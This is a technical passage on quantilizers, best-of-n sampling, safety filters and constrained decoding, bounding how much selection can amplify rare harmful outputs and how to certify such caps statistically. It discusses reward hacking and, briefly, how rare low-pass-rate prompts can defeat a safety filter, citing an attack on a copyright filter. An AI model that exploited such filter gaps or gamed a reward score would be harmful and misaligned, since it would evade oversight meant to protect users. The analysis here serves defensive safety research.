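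The average of this quantity over batches is an upper bound on the KL divergence. To see why, suppose we record the whole batch and the position of the chosen draw, and compare this record with one where the position is chosen uniformly at random. The density ratio for position j is n·λ_j, so the KL divergence between the two records is the average of the sum above. Discarding everything except the chosen output cannot increase the divergence, and a uniformly random choice from the batch follows P. We can therefore bound the KL divergence from the rule's own probabilities, without computing P(x) for any output. For ordinary best-of-n the bound is ln n, which exceeds the KL formula by nearly 1 nat when n is large.

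### Sampling from the top k of n draws

A simple way to approximate a quantilizer with q = k/n is to draw n outputs, rank them by utility and return one of the top k at random. Each draw is returned with probability at most 1/k, so no output becomes more than n/k times as likely as under the base distribution. For the top 10 of 100 draws, this limit is ten times.

Sriraman and Block (2026) propose this procedure in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* as a remedy for reward hacking, in which a system finds poor outputs that score well. They fix a cap M and choose among the top n/M draws, rounded up. They derive the procedure by maximizing the average score minus a penalty on probability above M times the base probability. The solution is an ideal quantilizer, which samples from the top 1/M of the base distribution.

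The separate cap lets a designer increase n without allowing more distortion. Suppose the score and the true preference disagree about which output is better for 1 in 1,000 pairs of base outputs. Sriraman and Block show that a procedure with cap M has a true win rate within 0.001·M of its win rate according to the score. For best-of-100, the difference can be up to 10 percentage points. For best-of-1,000, the bound is 100 percentage points, which is uninformative because win rates can't differ by more than that. Choosing among the top 100 of 1,000 keeps the difference to at most 1 percentage point.

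Best-of-n can still be a good choice. Sriraman and Block prove that with a well-chosen n, it has nearly the best possible worst-case guarantee on the true win rate. They expect it to remain the dominant method where performance does not need to keep improving as n grows. Huang and colleagues had earlier found best-of-n suboptimal for a different goal, the average true reward.

The threshold of a sampled quantilizer varies from batch to batch, which creates KL slack even without ties. Let v be the share of the base distribution that scores higher than x, and let G(v) be the probability that fewer than k of the other n − 1 draws score higher than x. The density ratio of x is then (n/k)·G(v). It reaches n/k at the very top, so the max-divergence is exactly ln(n/k), but it falls gradually around v = k/n, whereas an ideal quantilizer's ratio drops there at once. Averaging the log ratio over returned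 outputs gives

KL slack = (n/k) × ∫ G(v)·ln[1/G(v)] dv

The number of higher-scoring draws is binomial. For large k, we can approximate G(v) by the cumulative normal distribution Φ(z), where

z = (k − n·v)/√(k(1 − k/n))

Changing the variable from v to z gives

KL slack ≈ √((1 − k/n)/k) × ∫ Φ(z)·ln[1/Φ(z)] dz

and the last integral is about 0.90. The slack therefore shrinks with the square root of k. Numerical values for a cap of 10 confirm the approximation:

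| n | k | KL slack (nats) | 0.9·√((1 − k/n)/k) | Total variation distance from the ideal quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.854 | 0.349 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.283 | 0.270 | 0.119 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.087 | 0.085 | 0.038 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.012 |

The approximation is about 5% too low at k = 1 and k = 10 and becomes more accurate for larger k. Halving the slack takes about four times as many draws.

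The last column contradicts a remark by Sriraman and Block that the total variation distance from the ideal quantilizer is at most 1/n. For k = 1 and n = 10, the distance is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, which is greater than 1/n = 0.1. Their guarantee on win rates doesn't depend on this remark. It uses the difference in win rate from the ideal quantilizer, which is below 1/n. For the top 10 of 100 draws, the win rate is 94.6%, compared with 95% for the ideal quantilizer.

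### Targets that n draws cannot reach

The cap also limits what selection can achieve. Suppose a designer wants the outputs to follow some target distribution T. Wherever T(x) exceeds n·P(x), a rule with n draws falls short by at least the difference. Block and Polyanskiy conclude that the total variation distance between the output distribution and the target is at least

Σ max[T(x) − n·P(x), 0]

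If the target gives probability 0.5 to a solution that has base probability 0.001, then choosing among 100 draws can raise the solution's probability to at most 0.1, whatever scoring function is used. The distance to the target is therefore at least 0.4.

Sriraman and Block show that some distribution with a cap of n is exactly this far from the target. They clip the target at n·P(x), then move the excess probability to outputs still below the cap. For the three actions with safe probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and optimized probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, a cap of 2 lowers action 3 to 0.4. The excess of 0.4 goes to the other two actions, raising them to about 0.36 and 0.24. The largest ratio of new to safe probability remains 2, compared with 3.33 under the rescaling in Conformal Policy Control.

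Choosing among n draws from the safe policy can only produce distributions whose density ratio to that policy is at most n, but it cannot produce all of them. For example, two draws include action 3 with probability 0.36, so no rule for choosing between them can return it 40% of the time. A soft filter with a pass rate of 0.5 can, because it may keep drawing until a sample passes.

How many draws a target needs depends on what is known about its divergence from P. Block and Polyanskiy determine how the number grows if the output distribution must come within a total variation distance ε of the target. Leaving out logarithmic factors, and constants in the exponent of the KL row, the worst cases are:

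| Known limit on the target | Draws needed to come within ε |
|---|---|
| Max-divergence at most D | e^D |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 at most D | e^D/ε |
| KL divergence at most D | e^(D/ε) |
| Total variation distance only | Possibly no number is enough |

The last row covers targets that give some probability to outputs that P never produces. No amount of selection can supply them.

A KL limit guarantees that a finite number of draws is enough, but the number can be enormous. Three targets can each have a KL divergence of 1 nat from P and still need very different numbers of draws. The first is P conditioned on an event of probability 1/e, or about 0.37. A filter comes within 0.1 of this target with 6 draws and within 0.01 with 11. The second target gives probability 0.11 to an event that has a probability of about 1 in 207,000 under P. To come within 0.1 of it, a rule must return the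 event at least 1% of the time, which takes about 2,000 draws. The third gives probability 0.011 to a far rarer event, and coming within 0.01 of it takes more than 10^38 draws.

The upper bound that Block and Polyanskiy prove for KL divergence is

n = 2/(1 − ε) × ln(2/ε) × e^(4·KL/ε)

For a KL divergence of 1 nat and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 1.6 × 10^18 draws. The example above needs only about 2,000, so the bound may be far from the true worst case. But both numbers grow exponentially in 1/ε, and a designer who knows only the KL divergence cannot tell whether a target needs 6 draws or thousands.

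Training may not avoid the problem. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study algorithms that sample from a base model, receive rewards and try to learn the best policy under a penalty on KL divergence from it. They prove that in the worst case, the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to the smaller of two quantities: the best policy's largest density ratio to the base model, and e^(R/β), where R is the maximum reward and β is the penalty's strength. This holds even if the algorithm can also sample from the other policies it considers during training.

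Foster and colleagues avoid this limit for texts generated token by token. Under additional assumptions about the reward and the model, their algorithm explores at each token and needs a number of samples that depends on the largest ratio for a single token rather than for the whole text. In the 40-bit example, the string of all ones has a ratio of 2^40, but redrawing each bit until it is a one takes only 80 single-bit draws on average. The cap of n is therefore guaranteed only if n counts draws of complete outputs and the procedure selects among them.

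## Several selection steps and pass rates that vary with context

Systems often select more than once. An answer may have to pass a format check and then a safety check, and an agent may choose among candidate actions at every step of a long task. If all the checks apply to complete outputs, the overall cap depends only on the fraction of outputs that pass every check. The caps multiply when each check applies only to the next step, so the overall cap can become very large.

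If two hard filters judge complete outputs and the procedure starts again with a fresh draw whenever either one rejects, its output follows P conditioned on passing both, regardless of which filter runs first. The cap on the density ratio is the inverse of the probability that a single draw passes both, and it is exact, as it is for one hard filter.

On the five-output base, suppose one filter accepts c, d and e (pass rate 0.30) and another accepts b, d and e (pass rate 0.40). Only d and e pass both, so the joint pass rate is 0.10 and the cap is 10. Multiplying the two separate pass rates would give 0.12 and a cap of 8.33, which is too low, because d and e become ten times as likely. The correct factor for the second filter is its pass rate among outputs that passed the first, which is 0.10/0.30, or one third.

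The same reasoning covers soft filters, if a(x) is the probability that x passes every check, and quantilizers that run after a filter. If the quantilizer takes the top 20% of what the first filter accepts, the cap is 1/(0.30 × 0.20) = 16.7, and output e reaches it.

### Selecting at every step

Now let the output be a sequence of steps, such as the tokens of a text or the actions in a plan. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. This holds for P and for Q, so

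Q(x)/P(x) = r₁·r₂·…·r_T

where r_t is the density ratio of step t given the earlier steps. If each step has a cap, the cap for the whole sequence is the product of the step caps.

An agent that quantilizes each of five steps with q = 0.1 can therefore make a plan up to 10⁵ = 100,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing complete plans once with q = 0.1 can make a plan at most 10 times as likely. If a harmful plan has a base probability of one in a million, its probability can rise to at most 10% when the agent quantilizes each step, and to at most 1 in 100,000 when it quantilizes complete plans.

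The largest ratio equals the product of the caps only if a single sequence reaches the cap at every step; otherwise it is smaller. A single sequence does so if each of five steps offers ten equally likely options and the utility function always ranks one of them highest. The agent then always returns the plan made of the five top-ranked options, which has a base probability of 1 in 100,000.

A designer who wants a cap of 10 over the whole sequence can also divide it equally among the steps. With five steps, q is 10^(−1/5), or about 0.63, at each step. With 100 steps, q rises to about 0.977, which allows almost no selection at any step.

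### A two-token example

Suppose a model writes two tokens. The first is A or B with probability 0.5 each. A valid second token follows A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.01. One procedure rejects whole sequences and starts again until it gets a valid one. Another keeps the first token and redraws only the second until it is valid. Both always return valid sequences, but their output distributions differ:

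| Sequence | Base probability | After rejecting whole sequences | Ratio | After filtering the second token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, valid | 0.450 | 0.989 | 2.20 | 0.5 | 1.11 |
| B, valid | 0.005 | 0.011 | 2.20 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Invalid | 0.545 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whole sequences pass with probability 0.455, so every valid sequence has a ratio of 1/0.455 = 2.20, and both divergences are 0.787 nats. Filtering the second token leaves the first token as it was. Half of the returned sequences therefore start with B, although valid sequences starting with B have a base probability of only 1 in 200. The max-divergence is ln 100 = 4.605 nats and the KL divergence is

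0.5 × ln(1/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(1/0.01) = 2.355 nats

The difference between the two KL divergences, 1.568 nats, is exactly the KL divergence of the second procedure's output distribution from the first's.

A step-by-step procedure can reproduce whole-sequence rejection if it also multiplies each first token's probability by the probability that a valid continuation follows. The resulting weights are 0.5 × 0.9 for A and 0.5 × 0.01 for B. After rescaling, the ratios for the first token are 1.978 for A and 0.022 for B. The ratios for the second token are 1.11 after A and 100 after B, as before. The product is 2.20 along either path. Multiplying the largest ratios from each step would give a cap of 198, far above the ratio for any sequence, because the two maxima lie on different paths.

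### Prompts with low pass rates

The first token can also stand for a user's prompt. Half of the users send A and half send B. "Valid" then means that the answer passes a safety filter. The procedure cannot reject a prompt and draw a different one, so it filters only the second token. For users who send B, accepted answers become 100 times as likely, which exceeds the cap of 2.20 that one might infer from the first candidate's average pass rate of 45.5% across prompts.

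Write p(x) for the pass rate on prompt x. With a hard filter, the accepted answers to that prompt have a density ratio of 1/p(x), and the KL divergence is ln(1/p(x)). The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average of ln p(x) is at most the logarithm of the average p(x). Reversing the signs gives

E[ln(1/p(x))] ≥ ln(1/E[p(x)])

with equality only if all prompts have the same pass rate. In the example, the left side is 2.355 and the right side is 0.787. For a hard filter, the average pass rate therefore gives a lower bound on the average KL divergence, where a safety argument needs an upper bound.

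An operator might instead divide accepted answers by all candidates in a long log. Prompt B produces far more candidates per answer, so it counts for more in this pass rate. The average number of draws per request is E[1/p(x)], which is 50.6 in the example, so about 2% of logged candidates pass. The logarithm of 50.6, which is 3.92, is a valid upper bound on the average KL divergence, again by Jensen's inequality, but 50.6 does not cap the density ratio for prompt B.

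Rare prompts can have almost no effect on such averages. Suppose 999 prompts in 1,000 have a pass rate of 0.5 and the remaining one has a pass rate of one in a million. The average is still 0.4995, but on the rare prompt, filtering makes each accepted answer a million times as likely. A user looking for a harmful answer can send that prompt every time. Cohen's attack on the copyright filter relied on prompts of this kind.

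Fixing the maximum number of tries gives all prompts the same cap without measuring p(x). If the procedure returns a refusal message after 10 failed tries, no other answer becomes more than 10 times as likely on any prompt. But the procedure refuses difficult prompts more often, and it refuses about 90% of requests with prompt B.

### Token masking in language models

Developers who need a language model to produce valid code or structured data commonly filter each token. Before each draw, a program sets to zero the probability of every token that cannot legally continue the text, then rescales the rest. This technique, called constrained decoding, has the same effect as redrawing a token until a permitted one appears, but it needs only one draw. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains that researchers turned to it because rejecting whole outputs is inefficient.

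*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that after each masked step, the text can still be completed into a valid output. According to *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), such guarantees cover which outputs can appear, but do not ensure that generation stops or that a finished program does what it should.

The guarantee also does not cover the probabilities of valid outputs. *Attention Meets Reachability* shows that masked sampling does not always match the base model conditioned on validity, which would require weighting each token by the probability that the output will be valid once completed. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with 32 equally likely five-bit strings, of which 17 are valid. Conditioning on validity gives each valid string a probability of 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

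In this example, the only valid strings are 00000 and the 16 that begin with 1. The model chooses 0 as the first bit half of the time, and after a 0, the mask forces every later bit to be 0. Masking therefore makes the all-zero string 16 times as likely as it is under the base model, compared with 32/17 = 1.88 times under whole-sequence rejection. The KL divergence is 1.386 nats with masking and 0.633 with rejection. With 40 bits and the same rule, masking would make the all-zero string about 550 billion times as likely, while whole-sequence rejection would not double the probability of any string.

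These examples show how large the distortion can be, not how large it usually is. If every permitted token has about the same chance of leading to a valid ending, masking comes close to conditioning on validity. More exactly, let p_t be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t. A valid sequence has a density ratio of

1/(p₁·p₂·…·p_T)

so the two methods agree if this product is the same for every valid sequence. The decoder computes each p_t when it rescales the probabilities. It can therefore report the exact density ratio of every sequence it returns.

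The same pass rates can be used to correct the distribution. If the procedure accepts each masked sequence with probability p₁·p₂·…·p_T, and otherwise starts again, the accepted sequences follow P conditioned on validity. The acceptance rate then equals the pass rate of whole-sequence rejection, so the correction removes all the efficiency gained by masking. Dividing the acceptance probabilities by a known upper bound on the product recovers some of the gain if the bound is below 1. In the two-token example, the bound is 0.9, so the procedure can accept every valid sequence starting with A and about 1.1% of those starting with B, which raises the acceptance rate from 45.5% to 50.6%.

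Another approach estimates the probabilities of eventual completion and uses them to choose each token. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* describes one such algorithm, Adaptive Sampling with Approximate Expected Futures. Errors in the estimates change the output distribution, so the exact method's cap may not hold. *GrammarRL* (2026) calls the exact computation generally impractical for models that write token by token. It instead trains a model with masking active and rewards for complete sequences, so that training can account for what follows each token.

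### Quantilizers in repeated games

The caps multiply in the same way when an agent acts repeatedly. According to MIRI, Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and this multiplication can produce such behaviour. Suppose an agent makes five trades. In the base distribution, each trade is aggressive with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and aggressive trades earn the most. The market crashes only if all five are aggressive, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000. A quantilizer that selects each trade separately with q = 0.1 makes every trade aggressive, so the market crashes every time.

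The outcome is much better if the harms simply add up. Suppose each aggressive trade does 1 unit of damage, whatever happens in the other rounds. The expected damage over five rounds then rises from 0.5 to 5 units, a factor of 10. In general, if the base distribution in each round does not depend on earlier rounds and the total cost is the sum of each round's separate cost, the factor 1/q applies to each term and so to the sum. Taylor also studied this special case, in which the rounds are independent games and both utility and cost add up.

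For harms that depend on a combination of actions, the agent can quantilize the whole series of actions at once. With q = 0.1, the probability of a crash is then at most 1 in 10,000. The agent also earns less. If it ranks series by the number of aggressive trades, the series it selects contain about 1.9 of them on average, compared with 0.5 in the base distribution and 5 when it selects each trade separately.

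Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal control, from April 2018, is a compromise. It applies to Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and the next state depends only on the current state and action. Each state has a known reward and a non-negative penalty. The penalty is unknown except that its average under a trusted reference policy is at most 1.

Let Z(s) be the probability of finding the agent in state s at a random time, with earlier times more likely if the designer discounts the future. The average penalty under a new policy is at most the largest ratio of its Z(s) to the reference policy's Z(s). In the worst case, the whole penalty lies on the state with the largest ratio, so this bound is exact. Kosoy's agent therefore maximizes

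average reward − η × largest ratio of Z(s) to the reference

where η sets how much weight the penalty receives. The cap now concerns the time the agent spends in each state rather than the probability of a complete history, so it does not have to grow with the number of steps.

Unlike an ordinary quantilizer, this agent does not sample from a top fraction, because policies cannot produce every distribution over states. It does not need to remember how it reached the current state. If the discount is geometric, meaning that each step counts a fixed fraction less than the one before, its rule for choosing actions also stays the same over time. The agent may have to choose actions at random, whereas a pure reward maximizer never has to. Kosoy gives an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem. LessWrong's *Quantilization* lists a follow-up, published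 the same day, on computing an exact policy.

These results assume a finite number of states, known rules for moving between them, and a penalty that depends only on the state. Because of the last assumption, whether the method prevents the market crash depends on what the state records. If it records only the latest trade, always trading aggressively raises the largest ratio to 10, which the agent may accept. If it also records how many aggressive trades came before, the state "five aggressive trades" has a ratio of 100,000, and any substantial η makes the agent avoid it. The designer therefore has to know which parts of the history could matter for harm, but not how harmful they are. Kosoy left environments with unknown rules or continuous states for later work.

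### Training on selected outputs

Running a selection procedure for every request takes a lot of compute. To avoid this, a commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests running it once at large scale and training a new model, the student, on the selected outputs. The distribution of selected outputs has a density ratio of at most M, but the student only approximates that distribution, and a close approximation on average does not limit the student's largest ratio.

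Suppose the student follows the selected distribution 99.9% of the time and otherwise prints one particular text with base probability 10^(−12). The KL divergence of the selected distribution from the student's is about 0.001 nats, which is an excellent fit by the usual training measure, but the text is now about a billion times as likely as under the base model. Testing the student on held-out selected outputs would almost certainly not reveal this, because the text hardly ever occurs among them.

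A good fit does preserve a weaker guarantee. If a harm has base probability 1 in 100,000 and the selection procedure has a cap of 10, the harm's probability among selected outputs is at most 1 in 10,000. If the selected distribution's KL divergence from the student is at most 0.001 nats, the data processing inequality limits the student's probability of harm to about 1 in 735. For rarer harms, this limit approaches 1 in 1,000, a floor set by the quality of the fit rather than by the harm's rarity under the base distribution.

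Small errors can also accumulate over a sequence. If a student makes some action 5% too likely at each of 200 steps, the sequence becomes about 17,000 times too likely. How a student turns predictions into actions can cause further departures. For the robot in the Hopper task, Carey trained networks to predict whether people moved each joint backward, forward or not at all, then used the average prediction as the action. If people move a joint forward half the time and backward half the time, the average is no movement, which has an infinite density ratio if people never chose it.

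Training for reward with a penalty for departing from the base distribution has a similar weakness. Carey's post *When to use quantilization* says that agents that maximize a mixture of utility and similarity to the base distribution tend to settle on a single action. The density ratio at that action is the inverse of its base probability, and it has no upper limit if actions are continuous.

GrammarRL also uses a penalty on the KL divergence, which encourages the model to spread its probability over many outputs. With rewards between 0 and R and a penalty of strength β, the ideal policy gives each output at most e^(R/β) times its probability under the base model. Real training stops short of this ideal. If the final policy's score, after subtracting the penalty, is β·δ below the best possible score, its KL divergence from the ideal policy is δ. Even when δ is small, the ratio can be large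 on a rare output.

Repeated rounds of training weaken the cap even if each round is perfect. Suppose each round trains only on the top 10% of the previous model's outputs and imitates them exactly. After three rounds, the cap relative to the original model rises from 10 to 1,000. Another commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a related scheme, in which a model keeps training on its own outputs, so that the top fraction it aims for drifts upward. A user would keep asking for the work of a pretty good biologist rather than the world's best, while the model's standard for pretty good research rises over time. The commenter does not know whether this would be safer. The post's author replies that a gradual path from ordinary human performance to a dangerous model seems entirely plausible.

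A designer who can compute output probabilities can restore a cap after training with the rule from CP-k, using the original model P in place of the safe model. The procedure accepts an output x from the student only if the student's probability of x is at most M·P(x). With M = 20 and a pass rate of 0.95, the cap relative to P is 20/0.95, or about 21. These probabilities usually can't be computed for a model that reasons privately, and the simplest way to keep the cap is then to run the selection on the original model for every request.

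## Certifying the cap from a measured pass rate

A filter that runs on the original model has a cap of 1/p, where p is the pass rate, but its designer rarely knows p and has to estimate it. Checking whether any output is much more frequent in a sample of returned outputs than in a sample of base outputs can reveal a broken cap. However, no number of samples can rule one out, because the largest ratio may belong to an output that neither sample contains.

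Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, prove the corresponding result for privacy. They ask whether an outsider who can run an algorithm, but knows nothing about how it works, can verify the strict form of differential privacy, which bounds the max-divergence in both directions. Their proof uses algorithms with only two possible results, one common and one rare. Suppose the standard allows a ratio of at most e^0.1 = 1.105, and the rare result has these probabilities:

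| Algorithm | Rare result, dataset 0 | Rare result, dataset 1 | Ratio of larger to smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the standard | 0.905 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.105 |
| Violates the standard | 0.905 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 905,000 |

If a tester runs either algorithm 1,000 times on each dataset, the chance of seeing the rare result at least once is below 0.2%. The number of runs needed to tell the algorithms apart is almost inversely proportional to the probability of the rare result. Since that probability can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of runs works for every algorithm.

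Gilbert and McMillan also show that verifying privacy is at least as hard as breaking it, and their argument carries over to selection. If 1,000 outputs were enough to verify a cap, they would also be enough to distinguish the base distribution from the output distribution of any procedure that clearly exceeds the cap. Suppose a procedure returns ordinary base outputs except once in a million times, when it prints a text with base probability 10⁻¹⁸. That text has a density ratio of 10¹², yet 1,000 outputs would reveal the difference only about 0.1% of the time.

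A weaker guarantee, Q(A) ≤ M·P(A) + δ, can be tested with finitely many runs. In the worst case, the number of runs grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs, and detecting an excess of size α takes on the order of 1/α² runs, or 10¹⁶ for an excess of 10⁻⁸. Even the strict standard can be tested given a full description of the algorithm's probabilities, provided none is zero, but the number of runs then grows at least as fast as the inverse of the smallest probability, so this doesn't help with long texts.

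### Unseen outputs cannot break the bound

When the selection rule is a known filter, the density ratio of an output x is a(x)/p, where a(x) is the probability that the filter accepts x and p is the overall pass rate. Since a(x) cannot exceed 1, the ratio is at most 1/p for every output, including those missing from the sample, so only p has to be estimated. Any outputs that the filter would accept but the sample misses raise the true pass rate and so lower the cap.

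The same sample can be far less informative about other quantities. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) studies rules that choose among several draws to approximate a target distribution. Each draw has a weight of at most 1, proportional to the ratio of the target density to the density it was drawn from. Suppose 50 draws all have weight 0.01. If every response has this weight, the target equals the distribution the draws came from. But if 1% of responses have weight 1, those responses hold about half of the target's probability, and 50 draws miss all of them 60% of the time.

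Kurennoy and colleagues conclude that sampled responses and their weights cannot certify a small distance from the target. In their example, a certifier sees 50 draws and must bound the total variation distance for a rule that chooses among 17 draws. Any bound valid with 95% confidence must be at least 0.33 in at least 45% of cases, even if the true distance is zero.

If a sample misses rare high-weight responses, the estimated cap is too high, which errs on the side of caution. A soft filter accepts each response with a probability equal to its weight, and the cap is one divided by the pass rate. If 1% of responses have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0.01, the pass rate is 0.0199 and the cap is about 50. A sample that misses the 1% would give a pass rate of 0.01 and a cap of 100.

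### A lower confidence bound on the pass rate

An observed pass rate can still be too high by luck, so the cap has to come from a lower confidence bound:

1. Fix the filter, the base model, the prompt and the sampling settings.
2. Choose a number N and draw N independent outputs from the base distribution.
3. Run the filter once on each output and count the acceptances, k.
4. Compute the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound p_L, the pass rate at which k or more acceptances would have a probability of exactly 5%.
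5. Report 1/p_L as the cap and ln(1/p_L) as the bound on the max-divergence and the KL divergence, both with 95% confidence.

In symbols, p_L solves

Σ (N choose j)·p_L^j·(1 − p_L)^(N−j) = 0.05

where j runs from k to N. Equivalently, p_L is the 5% quantile of a Beta(k, N − k + 1) distribution, which standard statistical software can compute. The chance that the draws produce a p_L above the true pass rate is at most 5%.

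With 20 acceptances in 1,000 draws, the observed pass rate is 0.02, which suggests a cap of 50. But p_L is only about 0.0133, so the certified cap is about 75. The gap closes as the sample grows:

| Draws | Acceptances | p_L | Certified cap | ln(1/p_L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.0036 | 281 | 5.64 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.0133 | 75.2 | 4.32 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.0178 | 56.3 | 4.03 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 0.0193 | 51.9 | 3.95 |

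For a harm with base probability 1 in 100,000, the second row limits the probability after filtering to about 1 in 1,330, compared with 1 in 2,000 if the pass rate were known to be 0.02. The base probability needs separate justification, because the certificate bounds only the factor by which filtering can multiply it.

The number of acceptances matters most. With 20 acceptances, which take about 20/p draws to collect, the certified cap is about 1.5 times the reciprocal of the observed pass rate. A single acceptance in 1,000 draws certifies a cap no better than about 19,500. If none of the 1,000 draws is accepted, p_L is zero and there is no finite certificate. The data still show, with 95% confidence, that p is below 0.003, but this bounds 1/p from below, and a cap requires a bound from above. A limit of n tries per request still gives a cap of n without any measurement.

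The designer must also decide in advance when to stop drawing. Checking the bound after every batch and stopping once it is low enough raises the chance of a false certificate above 5%. The designer can instead draw until the filter has accepted a preset number of outputs. The formula for p_L stays the same, because "the 20th acceptance comes by draw 1,000" is equivalent to "at least 20 of the first 1,000 draws pass". A filter in ordinary use produces such data, since it draws until an output passes. If 20 requests with the same prompt took 1,000 draws in total, the certified cap is 75.

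### Quantilizer thresholds estimated from data

A quantilizer's designer usually estimates its threshold from calibration draws as well. Suppose the intended q is 0.01. The designer scores 1,000 base outputs, fixes the threshold at the 10th-largest utility, and then returns only fresh draws that score at least that high. If utilities are continuous and never tie, the true base probability above the threshold follows a Beta(10, 991) distribution, whatever the distribution of the utilities.

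The average of this distribution is 10/1,001, close to 0.01, but its 5% quantile is about 0.0054. The density ratio can therefore be near 184 when the designer intended 100, and it exceeds 100 in about 54% of calibrations. The 5% quantile is also the Clopper–Pearson bound for 10 acceptances in 1,000 draws, so a designer who fixed the rank in advance can certify a cap of 184 from the calibration data alone.

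To certify a cap of 100 with 95% confidence, the designer can set the threshold at the 16th-largest utility instead, which lets through about 1.6% of outputs on average. More calibration data bring this average closer to the 1% that a cap of 100 requires. With the threshold at the 1,000th-largest of 100,000 utilities, the certified cap is about 105. If utilities tie, these bounds remain valid as long as the filter accepts everything at the threshold. A filter that accepts only higher utilities may accept far fewer outputs, or none.

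Thresholds chosen by rank are common in conformal prediction, a family of methods that set error limits from calibration data. *Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, 2026) uses one for a robot controller that draws several short action sequences, discards those that fail a safety check, and executes the one remaining that a learned value function ranks highest. The safety check includes a margin for errors in forecasting a moving hazard. For a tolerated failure rate of 1% and 1,000 recorded episodes, the rule sets the margin from the 10th-largest forecast error. The guarantee is that, averaged over calibration sets, a new episode exceeds that error with probability 10/1,001.

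This kind of average is less useful for a cap, which depends on the inverse of the probability above the threshold. When the threshold is the 10th-largest of 1,000 values, the inverse averages 1,000/9, or about 111. If the designer recalibrated for every request, that average would be the cap over all requests. Returning one of the top 10 calibration outputs themselves, with a new batch for each request, would lower the cap to 100.

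### What the certificate assumes

The certificate requires a fixed filter, independent draws, the same base model and contexts as in the measurement, and a record of every rejected draw.

A filter chosen for its measured pass rate is not fixed in this sense. Suppose a designer tries 100 filters, each with a true pass rate of 0.01, on 1,000 separate draws each, and reports the one with the most acceptances. Any count of 16 or more certifies a cap below the true value of 100, and the chance that at least one filter reaches 16 is over 99%. Freezing the chosen filter and measuring it again on new draws fixes this. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026), which derives bounds on a language model's error, similarly freezes the model and the tool used to analyse it, then uses a separate stream of calibration data. A filter also needs a new certificate if it changes after the measurement, for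 example because a provider updates the model that acts as judge.

Dependent draws give less information about the pass rate than the same number of independent draws. Suppose a faulty random seed makes a system produce 50 distinct outputs, each repeated 20 times, and one of the 50 passes. A log with one verdict per draw will then contain 20 acceptances in 1,000 draws. Treating these draws as independent would certify a cap of 75, but the system made only 50 independent draws, and one acceptance in 50 certifies a much looser cap of about 975.

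If an update to the base model lowers the pass rate from 0.02 to 0.01, the cap rises to 100 while the old certificate still gives 75. A change in the mix of prompts can have the same effect. Because pass rates differ by prompt, a pooled rate does not cap the ratio for any particular prompt. Measuring 100 prompts separately, each with 99.95% confidence, gives 95% confidence in all 100 caps together. With 20 acceptances in 1,000 draws, this raises the cap for a prompt only from 75 to about 118. For shifts in context during use, Prinster and colleagues point to monitoring with conformal martingales, which are running statistics that grow when new data stop resembling the calibration data.

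In a task with several steps, selecting actions can change the contexts that come later. The robot controller's pass rate depends on its current state, and an action can pass the safety check yet lead to a state where few actions pass. In one test by Moroncelli and Roveda, a blocked zone lay across a route that a simulated vehicle had learned. The basic controller completed the task safely in 81% of runs, and a version that also favoured actions with safe continuations did so in 99%. A pass rate measured at the starting position would not reveal a low pass rate further along the route.

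Missing rejections make the measured pass rate too high. Suppose the filter rejects 980 of 1,000 draws, but the software loses half of these rejections, perhaps because it records only completed checks. The log then contains 20 acceptances in 510 draws, which certifies a cap of 38. The full data has a pass rate of 2%, which suggests a cap of 50 even before allowing for sampling error.

The log must also record what happened after acceptance. If a procedure ranks the accepted outputs of a batch and returns the best one, the ranking is further selection, and 1/p no longer caps the ratio. For batches of N draws, Moroncelli and Roveda prove that the KL divergence is at most ln(N/p_N), where p_N is the probability that a batch contains at least one accepted draw. The density ratio is at most N/p_N for the same reason. The procedure returns an output in any set A with probability at most N·P(A),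 and conditioning on a successful batch divides this bound by p_N. With a pass rate of 0.5 and batches of eight, the cap is about 8.03, compared with 2 for the filter alone. A designer can estimate p_N by counting successful batches and apply the Clopper–Pearson bound to that count.

The certificate does not cover editing a rejected output instead of discarding it. When no sample passes, the robot controller may move an action to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. Moroncelli and Roveda prove that if many actions land on a boundary to which the original policy assigns zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite, however small the edits.

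### Methods that weight outputs

A filter's acceptance probability cannot exceed 1, but methods that reweight outputs have no upper limit on their weights unless they assume or impose one.

Foster and colleagues assume a cap on the density ratio. Part of their algorithm samples from a distribution that reweights each base probability by e^(f(x)/β), where f is an estimated reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The density ratio is e^(f(x)/β)/Z, where Z is the average of e^(f/β) over the base distribution. You can estimate Z from base draws and their estimated rewards, without knowing output probabilities, but a rare output can dominate the average. Suppose e^(f/β) is 1 million for one output with base probability 1 in 10,000, and 1 for every other output. Then Z is about 101, and the rare output has a 99% probability under the target distribution. A sample of 1,000 base draws has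 a 90% chance of missing that output, in which case the estimate of Z is 1.

An assumed limit on the density ratio of the best policy, called the coverage coefficient, keeps such cases under control. From this limit, the algorithm sets a rejection parameter M and estimates Z from

N = 4M·ln(4/δ)

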